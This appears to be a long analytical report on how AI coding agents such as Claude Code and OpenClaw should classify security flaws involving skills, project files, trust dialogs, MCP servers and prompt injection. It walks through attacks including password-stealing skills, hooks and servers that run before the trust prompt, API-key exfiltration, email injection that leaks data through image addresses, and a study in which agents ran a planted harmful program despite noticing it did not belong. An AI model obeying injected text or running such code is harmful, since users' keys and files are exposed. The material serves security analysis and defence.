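This answer holds up much better for experienced programmers than for other people. Axios reports that corporate workers outside engineering are also adopting these tools, and some of them may think of a skill as a set of written tips. The documentation has to be clear to the people who install skills, and neither Cato nor Anthropic has published evidence of what those people believe the prompt means. Anthropic's premise about what users understand is therefore weaker than its reply suggests, but Cato has not refuted it.

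### Choice and what the user could know

Users who choose to install a skill accept some risk, but only the risks they have some way of recognising. Reading Cato's modified skill would not have told them what the server was going to send, and the server's owner could have changed the script after they reviewed the skill. A later attacker could also have exploited users' trust in Anthropic. Cherny points out that anyone can download a skill, alter it and upload it again, so a user might think they are choosing Anthropic's GIF Creator when they are choosing a stranger's copy.

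The supplier can answer that not knowing what a skill will run is a warning. Users who can read code can refuse a skill that runs whatever a remote server sends, and others can rely on the publisher's reputation, as people do with most software. People usually install a word processor without inspecting its code, yet few would say they did not choose to install it.

This answer is strong if the user can tell who published the skill. If a catalogue displays a false author or lets a copy pass as the original, the user chose the skill based on wrong information. That information came from the catalogue, though, and the agent only ran the skill the user had selected.

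Auto mode has also become the default since Anthropic replied to Cato, so users may now consider whether to trust a skill only when they decide to install it. More therefore depends on that decision than it did in 2025.

### Missing boundaries

The strongest objection is to the claim that the skill crossed no boundary. If only a broken boundary counts as a vulnerability, a supplier that builds no boundaries can have no vulnerabilities. Under the official definition, an implicit policy counts even if no software enforces it. To conclude that there is no vulnerability because no boundary was crossed, the supplier has to assume that users are entitled to expect only the protections it chose to build.

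Some assumption of this kind is useful in practice, because users want many things from their software and a maintainer cannot treat every unmet wish as a security flaw. An enforced boundary gives both sides something they can test. Claude Code has one that is relevant to Cato's case, Anthropic's sandbox for shell commands. If the user had turned it on, it could have blocked the download, depending on which addresses the user allowed. If a skill could escape the sandbox, that would clearly be a vulnerability.

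Anthropic explains that if a user turns the sandbox on and it cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting makes this a hard failure instead. Under the default, Anthropic can point to the warning, but it can no longer say that the user chose to work without protection, because the user had turned the sandbox on.

Other researchers have argued that Anthropic should build a boundary while conceding that its absence is not a vulnerability. *Skipping the lock*, by the security company Silverfort, concerns the login credentials that Claude Code's command-line version stores on a Mac, which any program the user runs can read without a prompt. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, stores its credentials so that the Mac asks the user to confirm their identity before another program can read them. Silverfort calls the difference a design flaw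 but says that it "isn't technically a vulnerability". According to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS*, Anthropic closed the 25 June report within 19 minutes as informative, meaning that it planned no security fix, and nobody assigned a CVE ID.

Anthropic can argue that an attacker who already runs programs as the user has succeeded, whatever prompts the Mac shows. Expert Insights counters that many thieves run one script once and take what they can get, and that a prompt would stop them. The invoice skill that copies saved passwords is an attack of this kind.

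Silverfort's comparison with Claude Desktop is useful because it relies on Anthropic's own earlier judgment, not an outsider's, that secrets of this kind deserve a prompt on the same operating system. A similar comparison could be made between skills in Claude Code and those in the Claude API's closed container, but it is weaker because people use Claude Code for its ability to work with their own files and network.

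Backslash Security took a similar position in another dispute, about redirecting Claude Code's credentials to a different server. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker who can set a variable in the user's shell already controls the machine. Backslash agreed that this was not a vulnerability as such, but asked for a prompt that names the destination whenever a credential is about to go somewhere unusual. A missing protection can justify changing a product without being a vulnerability, but it becomes one if users could reasonably assume that the protection was there.

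### OpenClaw's security policy

OpenClaw runs on its user's computer and takes requests through chat services such as Slack and Telegram. Its central program, the gateway, receives the messages and passes them to an agent that can run commands. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, part of its current documentation, bases the rest of its policy on the assumption that one person, or a team whose members trust one another, controls each gateway.

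The March 2026 text of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* is most explicit about plugins. It places them in the "trusted computing base", the components that must behave properly for the system to be secure. An installed plugin is trusted as much as any other program on the machine. OpenClaw expects plugins to read files and run commands, so it rejects reports that only show a malicious plugin doing these things after the user installed it. The researcher must show that the plugin got past a boundary, for instance by loading without authentication or escaping from a sandbox. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* treats skills the same way, telling users to "treat skill folders as trusted code".

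OpenClaw trusts the model less than it trusts a plugin. Its policy states that the model "is not a trusted principal" (a principal is someone whose decisions carry authority in the system). OpenClaw assumes that outside text can manipulate the model, and relies on logins, tool limits, sandboxing and command approvals to contain the damage. Prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if it gets past one of these controls.

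OpenClaw has applied this rule to a flaw in its own software. The flaw, fixed in April 2026, let a manipulated model make lasting changes to the gateway's settings, including those that control how commands run. OpenClaw kept a list of settings the model must not change, but had added new settings without extending the list. It rated the flaw as high severity because the list was an explicit boundary between the model and the user, according to the advisory *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. The fix lets the model change only a short list of permitted settings.

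#### Boundaries that are off by default

OpenClaw's requirement that a report show a boundary bypass is harder to defend when OpenClaw leaves its boundaries switched off. Sandboxing is off by default in the March policy. Under the current documentation, the agent may also run commands on the user's computer without approval prompts, which OpenClaw calls "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". In that configuration, a model that OpenClaw does not trust can do anything the user's account is allowed to do. A hostile message could lead it to run a destructive command without bypassing any boundary, and a report of that attack would fail OpenClaw's test.

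In a post on its security plans, OpenClaw gives a practical reason for leaving approval prompts off: they arrive faster than people can read them, and users soon switch them off to get on with their work. It is experimenting with approvals that depend on the task, and says that users really care about one question, "did I want this to happen?" Under OpenClaw's present policy, however, what the user meant to authorise doesn't count unless a boundary enforces it.

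The documentation can also give readers the wrong impression of these defaults. OpenClaw's *Security* opens by saying that the product "ships with conservative defaults", and the examples that follow restrict who can reach the agent. The gateway on an ordinary computer accepts only local connections, and most chat services make an unknown sender go through a pairing step. These restrictions don't limit what the agent can do once it has accepted a request, so somebody who read only this page might not expect commands to run without a prompt.

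Turning on the tool sandbox would do little to contain an installed plugin, because plugins run inside the gateway's own process and the sandbox confines only the agent's tools. To contain a hostile plugin, the user would have to run the whole gateway in a container, which OpenClaw supports. OpenClaw's treatment of plugins is more consistent than its treatment of prompt injection, because it never suggests that a default sandbox would protect the user from plugins.

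#### Why a project would want such a rule

In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder lists "plugins execute code" among the typical false alarms in security reports and says that a written trust model gives the maintainers something concrete to cite when they close a report. The founder describes receiving up to fifteen reports a day. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project accumulated 1,309 security advisories, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 rated critical.

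These figures show how heavy the burden was, but OpenClaw used its own trust model to decide which reports were invalid, so they cannot show that the model separates valid reports from invalid ones correctly. The project did publish 535 advisories, so it was not using the policy to dismiss every report.

One of those published records is an advisory OpenClaw issued in March 2026 about a built-in function that lets plugins run commands. OSV's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) rates its severity 6.9 out of 10, but explains that the function crosses no additional boundary because plugins already have the same powers as OpenClaw itself. The remedy was a clearer statement in the security policy, along with advice to install only trusted plugins.

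OpenClaw added a sentence to its documentation after a researcher exposed a gap there, so that sentence cannot show what earlier users had agreed to. A supplier that relies on documentation to defend a feature should have written that documentation before the complaint. The product's behaviour may still have been reasonable all along.

#### How the policy changed during 2026

In February 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* excluded all "Prompt injection attacks" and already treated plugins as trusted code. By March, OpenClaw had narrowed the exclusion to prompt injection that bypasses no boundary, so it began to accept some reports that the February wording ruled out. In the same period, a revision titled *clarify trusted plugin boundary* made the policy stricter about plugins by requiring reports to show more than malicious behaviour by an installed plugin.

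OpenClaw has also changed what happens at installation. In May, its documentation described a built-in scan that blocked plugins with critical findings by default. By September, OpenClaw no longer did this. It now warns users before they install from a new source outside its own catalogue and ClawHub, the project's marketplace, and lets them supply their own program to approve or block installations. ClawHub still scans what it distributes, and OpenClaw does not install releases that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined.

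The new arrangement moves some of the work of checking plugins from OpenClaw to its users. However, OpenClaw classes ClawHub as a trusted source and shows no source warning for it, so a person who installs a hostile plugin from ClawHub has relied partly on OpenClaw's judgement in trusting it. The project therefore has some responsibility for the outcome, even if the gateway has no defect.

OpenClaw treated the automatic loading of plugins as a vulnerability because the user had not decided to install them. Earlier versions loaded plugins from any project folder in which the user started the agent, and gave them the same powers as installed plugins. GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026) records this as a flaw that let a malicious project run code "without an explicit trust or install step". OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) lists its severity score as 8.6.

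### The comparison with git's credential helper

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released a file from which people could reconstruct Claude Code's source code. The security company Phoenix Security began analysing the code that evening and soon reported a problem with Claude Code's authentication helpers. An authentication helper is a command, named in the settings, that fetches a key or password for an online service. Claude Code passes the setting's text to the shell, so anyone who controls the setting can run any command. Anthropic replied in under eight hours that this was by design and compared it to git's credential helper.

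Most developers use git to keep track of versions of their code. Its `credential.helper` setting names a command that supplies a password when git connects to a server, and git runs that command through the shell. Developers generally accept this because people normally write the setting for their own computers. An attacker who can already edit someone's personal git settings gains little from the helper.

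Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* calls the analogy with git's credential helper accurate but uses it to argue against Anthropic. According to Phoenix, the credential helper has led to seven CVE IDs since 2020 "for the same vulnerability class", and git's developers added protections after each one. Phoenix says Claude Code has no such protections.

The claim that the flaws belong to one class is doubtful. In the best-known case, CVE-2020-5260, a specially written web address could make git fetch one site's password and send it to another site. The developers fixed that but did not change the helper's ability to run commands. Git's history therefore supports Anthropic's position on whether a helper setting may run a command. It also supports a narrower version of Phoenix's point, that such a feature needs protection wherever untrusted text can reach it.

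A stranger can change the helper setting more easily in Claude Code than in git. Git reads the setting from the user's own configuration or from a file in the local copy of a project, and cloning a project does not copy that file. Claude Code can also read helper commands from a settings file that is cloned with the project. In an interactive session, the user must first say whether they trust the folder. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic Claude Code leak reveals critical command injection vulnerabilities* reports that Claude Code skips this step when it runs automatically, for example on a server that tests proposed changes to a project. Someone could then steal the server's access keys by proposing a change to the settings file.

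Anthropic's analogy works for a helper that users put in their personal settings, because they wrote or knowingly copied the command and asked for it to run. It does not work when a helper arrives on an automated server as part of a stranger's proposed change, because nobody there decided to trust the command.

Anthropic could still argue that the company made the decision when it set the agent to run on strangers' proposed changes. A stranger could also alter the project's test scripts, which the server might run even without the agent. This argument is good if the server already runs proposed code with access to its keys, but poor if the company only wanted the agent to read the change and comment on it.

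The disagreement is unresolved in the public record. *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), marks the entry "Disputed". Anthropic had closed the report as informative, but it was not yet a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it had no right to make the first decision on a CVE ID.

OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* gives a severity of 9.3 (critical). That score is for an attack over the network that needs no privileges or special conditions, but the record's description requires an attacker "who can influence authentication settings". Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and Phoenix is about how easily a stranger can do that, so the score doesn't help resolve it.

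### Judging the two installed invoice skills

In the honest version of the invoice skill, the agent runs a setup script that the user installed, and the script does what the description says. The agent has used a documented feature, and the skill's author has done nothing wrong. The skill could still be vulnerable if its author wrote the script so carelessly that a customer could run a command by putting it in the name field of an invoice. The author would then have to fix the skill, but Claude Code would not need to change.

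The version that steals passwords is a malicious skill and a misuse of the agent's ability to run code, because its author lied about what it does and wrote it to harm the people who installed it. Claude Code ran a script that the user had installed, with permissions that the user had given it, so its behaviour is a documented feature. The author's dishonesty does not make that behaviour a vulnerability.

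Suppose instead that Claude reads the script first and runs it even though the theft is plainly visible in the code. The user would have good reason to be disappointed in the model. But a model noticing malicious code is an imperfect form of detection, and under the CVE rules, getting past it would not normally count as a vulnerability.

The agent has a vulnerability if one of its enforced controls fails. This would be the case if the user had told Claude Code to ask before every shell command and a bug let the script run without asking, or if the prompt displayed one command while Claude Code ran another. Cato did not demonstrate that kind of failure, since the user approved the script that actually ran and only didn't know what it would do next. It would also be a vulnerability in the agent if the user had turned on a sandbox that blocked outside connections and the script still sent the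 passwords out. The skill's author would be acting just as maliciously in each of these cases.

The `allowed-tools` line is the hardest feature to classify, because the password-stealing skill's author could use it to approve the setup script in advance. Anthropic documents this, but users who rely on permission prompts to catch a bad skill may not expect that its author can turn them off. A CNA could reasonably accept the documentation as sufficient, or decide that the behaviour is surprising enough to be a vulnerability.

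## Project files: what does opening a folder authorise?

Installing a skill is at least a choice to add it to an agent, but people usually download a project just for its code. The agent also finds whatever else is in the folder, which can include settings, skills, MCP server definitions and a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code expects to be named CLAUDE.md. Teams include these files so that everyone on the project gets the same tools and permissions. In *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) observe that developers treat such files as information about the project and rarely review them as carefully as its code.

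Some of these files influence the model, and others control the program around it. The model reads skills and CLAUDE.md but may not follow them. According to Anthropic's manual, instructions in CLAUDE.md "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what Claude Code allows. Claude Code applies the settings without involving the model, so a hostile settings file can do damage even if there is no prompt injection.

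### The question in a folder-trust prompt

When a user starts an interactive session in a new folder, Claude Code shows a dialog before work begins. In the version that the security company Adversa AI tested in spring 2026, the dialog included the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Claude Code saves a yes, so the user normally answers once per folder.

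If the user answers yes, Claude Code applies project settings it had held back, such as rules that let particular commands run without a prompt. A few settings never take effect from a project's files, whatever the user answers. According to Anthropic, these include settings that would start a session in auto mode or in `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips permission prompts. Before version 2.1.257, a project could request `bypassPermissions`.

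Code editors had this kind of prompt before agents did. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has a feature called Workspace Trust, which lets users read the code in an untrusted folder by opening it in Restricted Mode. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, this mode disables agents and by default blocks the terminal, because a shell can run code automatically based on what a folder contains. Microsoft advises people to stay in Restricted Mode until they have reviewed the project.

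Restricted Mode suits people who want to look at a project before deciding whether to trust it, and some agents have a similar mode. In an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, ignores the project's settings and environment variable files, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. IBM's agent Bob also does not connect to the project's MCP servers and asks before running any tool, according to IBM's *Workspace trust*. Claude Code, by contrast, cannot be used at all in a folder the user declines to trust, according to Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), so anyone who wants Claude's help in judging a project has to trust the folder first or start the agent somewhere else.

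### Runs with nobody to ask

Programmers also run agents from scripts and on servers, where nobody is present to answer a dialog. Anthropic states that in such runs Claude Code "loads project-scoped servers without asking". These are the MCP servers that the project defines. Whoever sets up the run can block particular servers or tell Claude Code to ignore the project's settings, but has to know that this is necessary.

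As with authentication helpers, Anthropic can argue that whoever set up the run made the trust decision in advance, but that person may never have seen a server defined in a stranger's proposed change. A cautious default would treat a missing answer as a no, but this would break automated jobs that depend on a project's servers until somebody explicitly approved them.

### Settings that took effect before the answer

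Donenfeld and Vanunu found two ways for a project to act while the trust dialog was still waiting for an answer.

The first flaw involved MCP servers. An MCP server can be a program on the user's computer, and a project can specify the command that starts it. Claude Code normally asked the user to approve such servers, but the project's settings file could approve them in advance. When the researchers tried this with a command that opened the calculator, it opened on top of the dialog before they had answered it. They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 22 September and published it as CVE-2025-59536 in October.

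The other flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key, which Claude Code sends with each request to Anthropic. A project could change where those requests went. Because Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust prompt, a hostile project could collect the key even if the user then refused. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists a severity of 5.3 out of 10 for this flaw and 8.7 for the other. The lower score may understate the harm to a team, because Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that one stolen key could give an attacker access to files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025, two months after their report.

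Anthropic did not defend either behaviour as a feature. Claude Code acted before the user could answer the trust dialog, which was an explicit security policy built into the product. OpenClaw treated its own automatic loading of plugins from project folders as a vulnerability for a similar reason.

Accounts of the second fix differ. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it sends any requests. Adversa AI says the fix blocks the setting in project files altogether. If Anthropic only added the wait, Claude Code would still send the user's key to the attacker after the user trusted the folder, and Anthropic could answer that the user had agreed.

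### A yes that covered more than the dialog disclosed

Donenfeld and Vanunu's earliest report, from July 2025, concerned hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed moments and that a project can define in its settings. The dialog at the time mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code normally required approval before running a shell command, so the researchers expected hooks to require it too. Instead, their test command ran as soon as they accepted the dialog.

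Anthropic published a security advisory and fixed the problem in August by making the warning clearer. Hooks could still run after the user accepted, but the user now had a better idea of what they were agreeing to. Anthropic therefore treated a mismatch between what a dialog disclosed and what the program did as a security problem, even when the user had clicked to accept.

The dispute over project-supplied MCP servers concerns a similar gap. The original report is Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026. By then, Claude Code started a project's servers only after the user accepted the trust dialog. But a project could both define a server and approve it, so pressing Enter once was enough to start a stranger's program. The program needed no request from the model and ran outside any sandbox with the user's full privileges.

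Adversa mainly objects to the wording of the dialog. An earlier dialog warned that a project's MCP file could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced it with the general question about trust, which does not mention MCP servers. Adversa also argues that the phrase "execute files here" is misleading, because a server can read files anywhere in the user's account, including saved access keys and other projects.

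Adversa then tried the same attack on three other command-line agents. All four agents preselected "yes" when asking whether to trust the folder, and started the project's servers once the user agreed. They differed in what they told the user beforehand.

| Agent | Does the trust prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list each server? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
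| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No |

*The TrustFall Vulnerability* (Vaughan, 2026) calls OpenAI's Codex CLI "conspicuously absent" from the affected products and describes it as unaffected. Adversa's report cannot support that conclusion, because it lists only these four agents as tested. Adversa raised the problem with Anthropic but not with the other three vendors, because it had come to see the behaviour as a shared convention and argued that one can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor "but not a convention". The report therefore includes only Anthropic's position among the four vendors.

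#### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. By Adversa's paraphrase, Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for everything a project configures, and a user who accepts the dialog consents to all of that configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because the server started before the dialog, but the boundary is working as intended if the server starts afterwards.

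There is a good practical argument for this position. Developers who trust a project commonly run its build scripts and tests, and those could also steal their keys. The dialog does mention executing files. A team that has agreed on a set of tools also benefits if a new colleague gets them by opening the project, without approving each one.

Adversa accepts that Anthropic may decide where its boundary lies, but disputes that users know what they are agreeing to. It also points to an inconsistency in how Anthropic treats risky settings. When a project's files set `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. It showed no such warning when the files approved the project's own MCP server, although the server could run without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the warning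 was an additional layer of defence on one of them. Anthropic has since stopped accepting `bypassPermissions` from project files, which widens the difference in treatment.

The hooks advisory helps Adversa more than this comparison does, because it shows that Anthropic once regarded poor disclosure as worth an advisory even though the user had agreed. But the 2025 dialog wrongly suggested that Claude Code would ask for permission again. The newer dialog leaves out important information but makes no such suggestion, so Anthropic has a better defence here than it had for hooks.

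Neither side has measured what users believe they are accepting. Adversa says that whether users are making an informed decision is "not a close question", but offers no survey or experiment. SecurityWeek compares the prompt to Chrome's security warnings, which it says nearly everyone dismisses. If that is right, a longer warning might not stop many attacks, but it would still give careful users the information they need to refuse, as Gemini CLI's list of servers does.

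By November 2026, Anthropic's manual described a separate approval prompt for MCP servers that come with a project. It also says that Claude Code ignores a project's approval of its own servers while the folder is untrusted. This implies that the approval takes effect once the user trusts the folder, which is the arrangement Adversa objected to. Adversa would prefer Claude Code to accept such approvals only from places a project cannot control, such as the user's personal settings. Each developer on a team would then have to opt in once, which seems a small inconvenience in return for closing the gap.

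### Trust that extends to later changes

A folder's contents can change after the user has trusted it. Immersive Labs, a cybersecurity training company, described in August 2026 how this could affect the maintainer of an open-source project. The maintainer trusts their own folder. Months later a stranger proposes a bug fix, and the maintainer switches the folder to the stranger's version, called a branch, to review it. The branch also defines an MCP server. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, the server's command runs before they type anything.

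Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Trust in a folder covers content that the user later brings into it, including other branches, as it does in VS Code. In Anthropic's view, the prompt is not meant for "protecting against a malicious change to a repository you have already trusted".

Immersive Labs agrees that Anthropic's threat model implies this but thinks the model is wrong. It argues that trusting one's own project is different from trusting every branch that anyone may propose for it. The maintainer in this example switched branches to find out whether the change was acceptable. The comparison with VS Code shows that Anthropic followed an established convention, but it is weak evidence of what the maintainer understood. Few people think about future branches when they answer a question about a folder.

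Immersive Labs suggests that Claude Code store a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each configuration file when the user grants trust. If a file later changed, Claude Code would name it and ask for trust again. The company admits that legitimate changes would also cause prompts and that some users would click through them. But Claude Code would interrupt users only when a file that can start programs had changed.

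Immersive Labs says that its server started without any prompt, but Anthropic's November manual describes an approval prompt. Anthropic may have changed the product in between, or the tester may have used settings that turn the prompt off. Anthropic did not say in its reply that a second prompt should have appeared, and relied entirely on the original decision to trust the folder.

### Before, within and beyond consent

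These disputes become easier to compare once the timing of an action is separated from what the user knew when they agreed to it.

An agent has a vulnerability if it acts on a project's settings before the user has answered the trust dialog, because acting early bypasses a decision that the vendor left to the user. This is true regardless of what the user would have answered or how dangerous the setting is. CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 are both vulnerabilities of this kind. So is CVE-2026-33068, which let a project's settings make Claude Code skip the trust dialog until Anthropic fixed it in March 2026.

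If a user approves a prompt and the agent does what the prompt described, the agent is using a documented feature. If Gemini CLI names a server and the user agrees to start it, the user has authorised that server to run. If the server turns out to be malicious, its author is to blame, as with the password-stealing skill that a user installs.

In the intermediate case, the user says yes to a prompt and the agent then does something the prompt did not disclose. A CNA has grounds to recognise a vulnerability under the CVE rule on poorly documented or surprising defaults (4.1.3.2), but may also have grounds to decline under the rule on well-documented and widely known defaults (4.1.3.4). It would have to consider the prompt's wording at the time as well as the manual, because users are unlikely to have the manual open when they answer a prompt.

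Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI both start a project's servers once the user agrees, and an attacker could do the same damage through either. Under this approach, though, Copilot's behaviour is easier to call a vulnerability, because its prompt does not mention servers. The wording matters because a vendor that relies on consent as its defence has made the prompt part of its security. Anthropic's fix for hooks, for example, consisted largely of a better-worded prompt.

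### Asking an agent to examine untrusted code

People sometimes give an agent a project because they do not trust the project. In "Friendly Fire" (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, tested what happens when the project is hostile.

The researchers took a copy of a real open-source library and added a harmful program, along with documentation and other files that made the program look like part of the project's routine security checks. Then they asked an agent to test the library's security. They tested Claude Code in auto mode with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8), and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 in a similar mode called "auto-review". The library contained no hostile settings, skills or MCP servers, so the attack relied entirely on text and files that the agent came across during the testing.

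Both agents ran the harmful program without asking the user. Milanov and Khlaaf had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 ran the program despite detecting that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in some, Opus 4.8 ran it despite detecting a mismatch between the program and the source code supplied with it.

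The study shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no number of attempts or failures. The result is compatible with Claude's success in resisting Trajectory Labs' injections in auto mode, because Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of attacks, whereas AI Now refined a single attack for one task. An attacker who can keep adjusting a project until an agent accepts it is in a position more like AI Now's.

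AI Now informed both companies, although it considered the attack outside the scope of their disclosure policies. It reports no reply from either. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* covers a different attack. The researcher paraphrased Anthropic's response as calling auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This description fits the CVE rule on imperfect detection.

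It is harder to say what the user had authorised. AI Now notes that its attack works even if the user has not accepted a folder-trust dialog for the library. The request gave the library's location, so the agent could have started in another folder that the user had good reason to trust. A vendor therefore cannot easily argue that the user vouched for the code. It can argue that the request authorised the agent to run the code, since security testing often involves running a program, and a user who wanted the agent only to read the files could have said so.

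This argument has some force, but a careful human tester would run unknown code on an isolated machine. Anthropic's advice for handling untrusted content includes using virtual machines (simulated computers kept separate from the real one). A user might fairly expect an agent to take similar care, especially since, as AI Now points out, both companies promote their agents for finding flaws in open-source code. A CNA can consider a violated "claim" as well as a violated policy, so researchers would have a much stronger case if a supplier had advertised its agent as safe for examining hostile code, and not only as good at finding flaws.

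On the available evidence, Friendly Fire reveals a serious design weakness in both products, but the weakness does not clearly meet the definition of a vulnerability. In these modes, neither company had built a boundary between reading an untrusted project and running it, and the user had not clearly ruled out running it. It would be a much clearer case of a vulnerability if the user had asked the agent only to read the code, or had turned on a sandbox that then failed.

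The AI Now Institute advises more broadly against letting any agent that can execute arbitrary code take in untrusted data, and it doubts that better models or human oversight can solve the problem. It also warns that attackers can sometimes escape from sandboxes, although its demonstration did not attempt this. The experiment supports caution about running such reviews on a computer that holds valuable keys. But AI Now did not test how much harm an attacker could do on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing, so the experiment does not establish that reviews there are too dangerous to attempt.

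### The invoice skill in a downloaded project

In the third version of the running example, the user downloads someone else's billing project, which includes the invoice skill. Suppose the user starts Claude Code in the folder, accepts the trust dialog and asks for the March invoices. Claude picks the skill and requests permission to run the setup script, and the user approves. The agent has acted within the user's consent, because the dialog mentioned executing files in the folder, the script is one of those files, and the user had a second chance to refuse it. If the script steals passwords, its author has misused a documented feature.

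If Claude Code ran any part of the skill while the dialog was still open, that would be a vulnerability, even if the script only created an empty folder and the user was about to say yes.

The `allowed-tools` line makes the case less clear, because once the user trusts the folder, the skill's author can have the setup script run without another prompt, even in manual mode. The trust dialog that Adversa tested did not warn of this. A CNA has better grounds for calling this behaviour a vulnerability than it would with an installed skill, because this user never chose to add the skill to the agent.

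## Web pages and messages: instructions the user never chose

In the billing-project example, the user opened the folder and answered a question about it. Nobody asks the user about a web page the agent fetches, an email that arrives overnight or a bug report a stranger posts to a public project. The user has usually not read the text and may not know it exists, so a vendor cannot point to a moment when the user agreed to it. The dispute is instead about whether the flaw is in the model, for following the text, or in the agent program, for letting the result take effect.

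### A program that uses its authority for the wrong person

Security engineers knew this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a nearly true incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute. Tymshare had let the program write in the compiler's directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was also in that directory.

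A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The problem was that the compiler held permissions from both the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a token for the output file, but has none for the billing file and so cannot direct output there.

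An agent that reads its user's email is in a similar position. A stranger cannot open the user's files, but the agent can, and the stranger's email may lead the model to request that the agent open them. Unlike Hardy's customer, who ran the compiler, the stranger does not even run the agent.

The idea fits an installed skill less well. A program gets the authority of whoever runs it, and Hardy notes that a Trojan horse, a hostile program posing as a useful one, depends on this. The invoice skill that steals passwords is a Trojan horse in this sense, because the user chose to install it and its own script does the stealing. A web page gets no such authority, so its author can do harm only if the agent uses the user's authority on the author's behalf.

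Some agents become confused deputies through ordinary programming mistakes. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Microsoft (2026) found a similar flaw in a development version of AutoGen Studio, its tool for building agents. A web page could use a browsing agent to reach a privileged service on the same computer because the service did not properly check who was connecting. Microsoft fixed the problem before the affected part reached the public package.

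Both are easy to call vulnerabilities, since a developer can add the missing check without removing anything users want. Writing a check for whether a model is acting for its user or for a page's author is much harder.

### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, the database attack that programmers stopped with parameterised queries. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous if it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix.

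David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because a language model treats all its text the same way, using it to predict the next token. He expects training, scanning and labels on outside content to make attacks less likely.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could repair Hardy's compiler because its programmers knew, at each point in the code, whether it was writing statistics or a customer's output. In an agent, the model chooses each action while it runs, and its request to read a file looks the same whether the user or an email prompted it.

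David C therefore advises developers to put their main safeguards outside the model and to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but not open the user's files. The rule is simple to enforce, but it would prevent much of what people want from an email agent, such as reading a customer's question and looking up the order. David C says some systems cannot tolerate the remaining risk and may be poor uses for a language model.

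David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, although he doubts that anyone can eliminate it. The CVE definition allows this because it does not require a weakness to have a complete fix. But a CVE ID identifies a particular flaw in a particular product, so anyone who reports an agent still has to say what is wrong with it beyond the fact that it contains a language model.

### Thacker's argument that injection is only the delivery

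In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Joseph Thacker argues that prompt injection is a way of delivering an attack. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter whom companies pay for reporting flaws, once considered it a flaw in itself. He now estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real flaw is that the application lets the model take the harmful action an injection requests.

Thacker's examples concern an application that lets people ask a model about their email. An attacker sends the user a message containing instructions for the model, and the user later asks for a summary of the inbox. Thacker describes three ways the summary could reach the attacker.

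| How the private text leaves | Thacker's remedy |
|---|---|
| The model adds an image to its answer, with the private text in the image's web address. The user's browser loads the image and so sends the text to the attacker's site. | Load images only from trusted sites, or ask the user first. |
| The agent emails the summary to the attacker. | Ask the user to approve outgoing messages. |
| The agent requests a web page from the attacker's site, with the private text in the address. | Block web requests, ask the user first, or fetch only addresses the user has supplied. |

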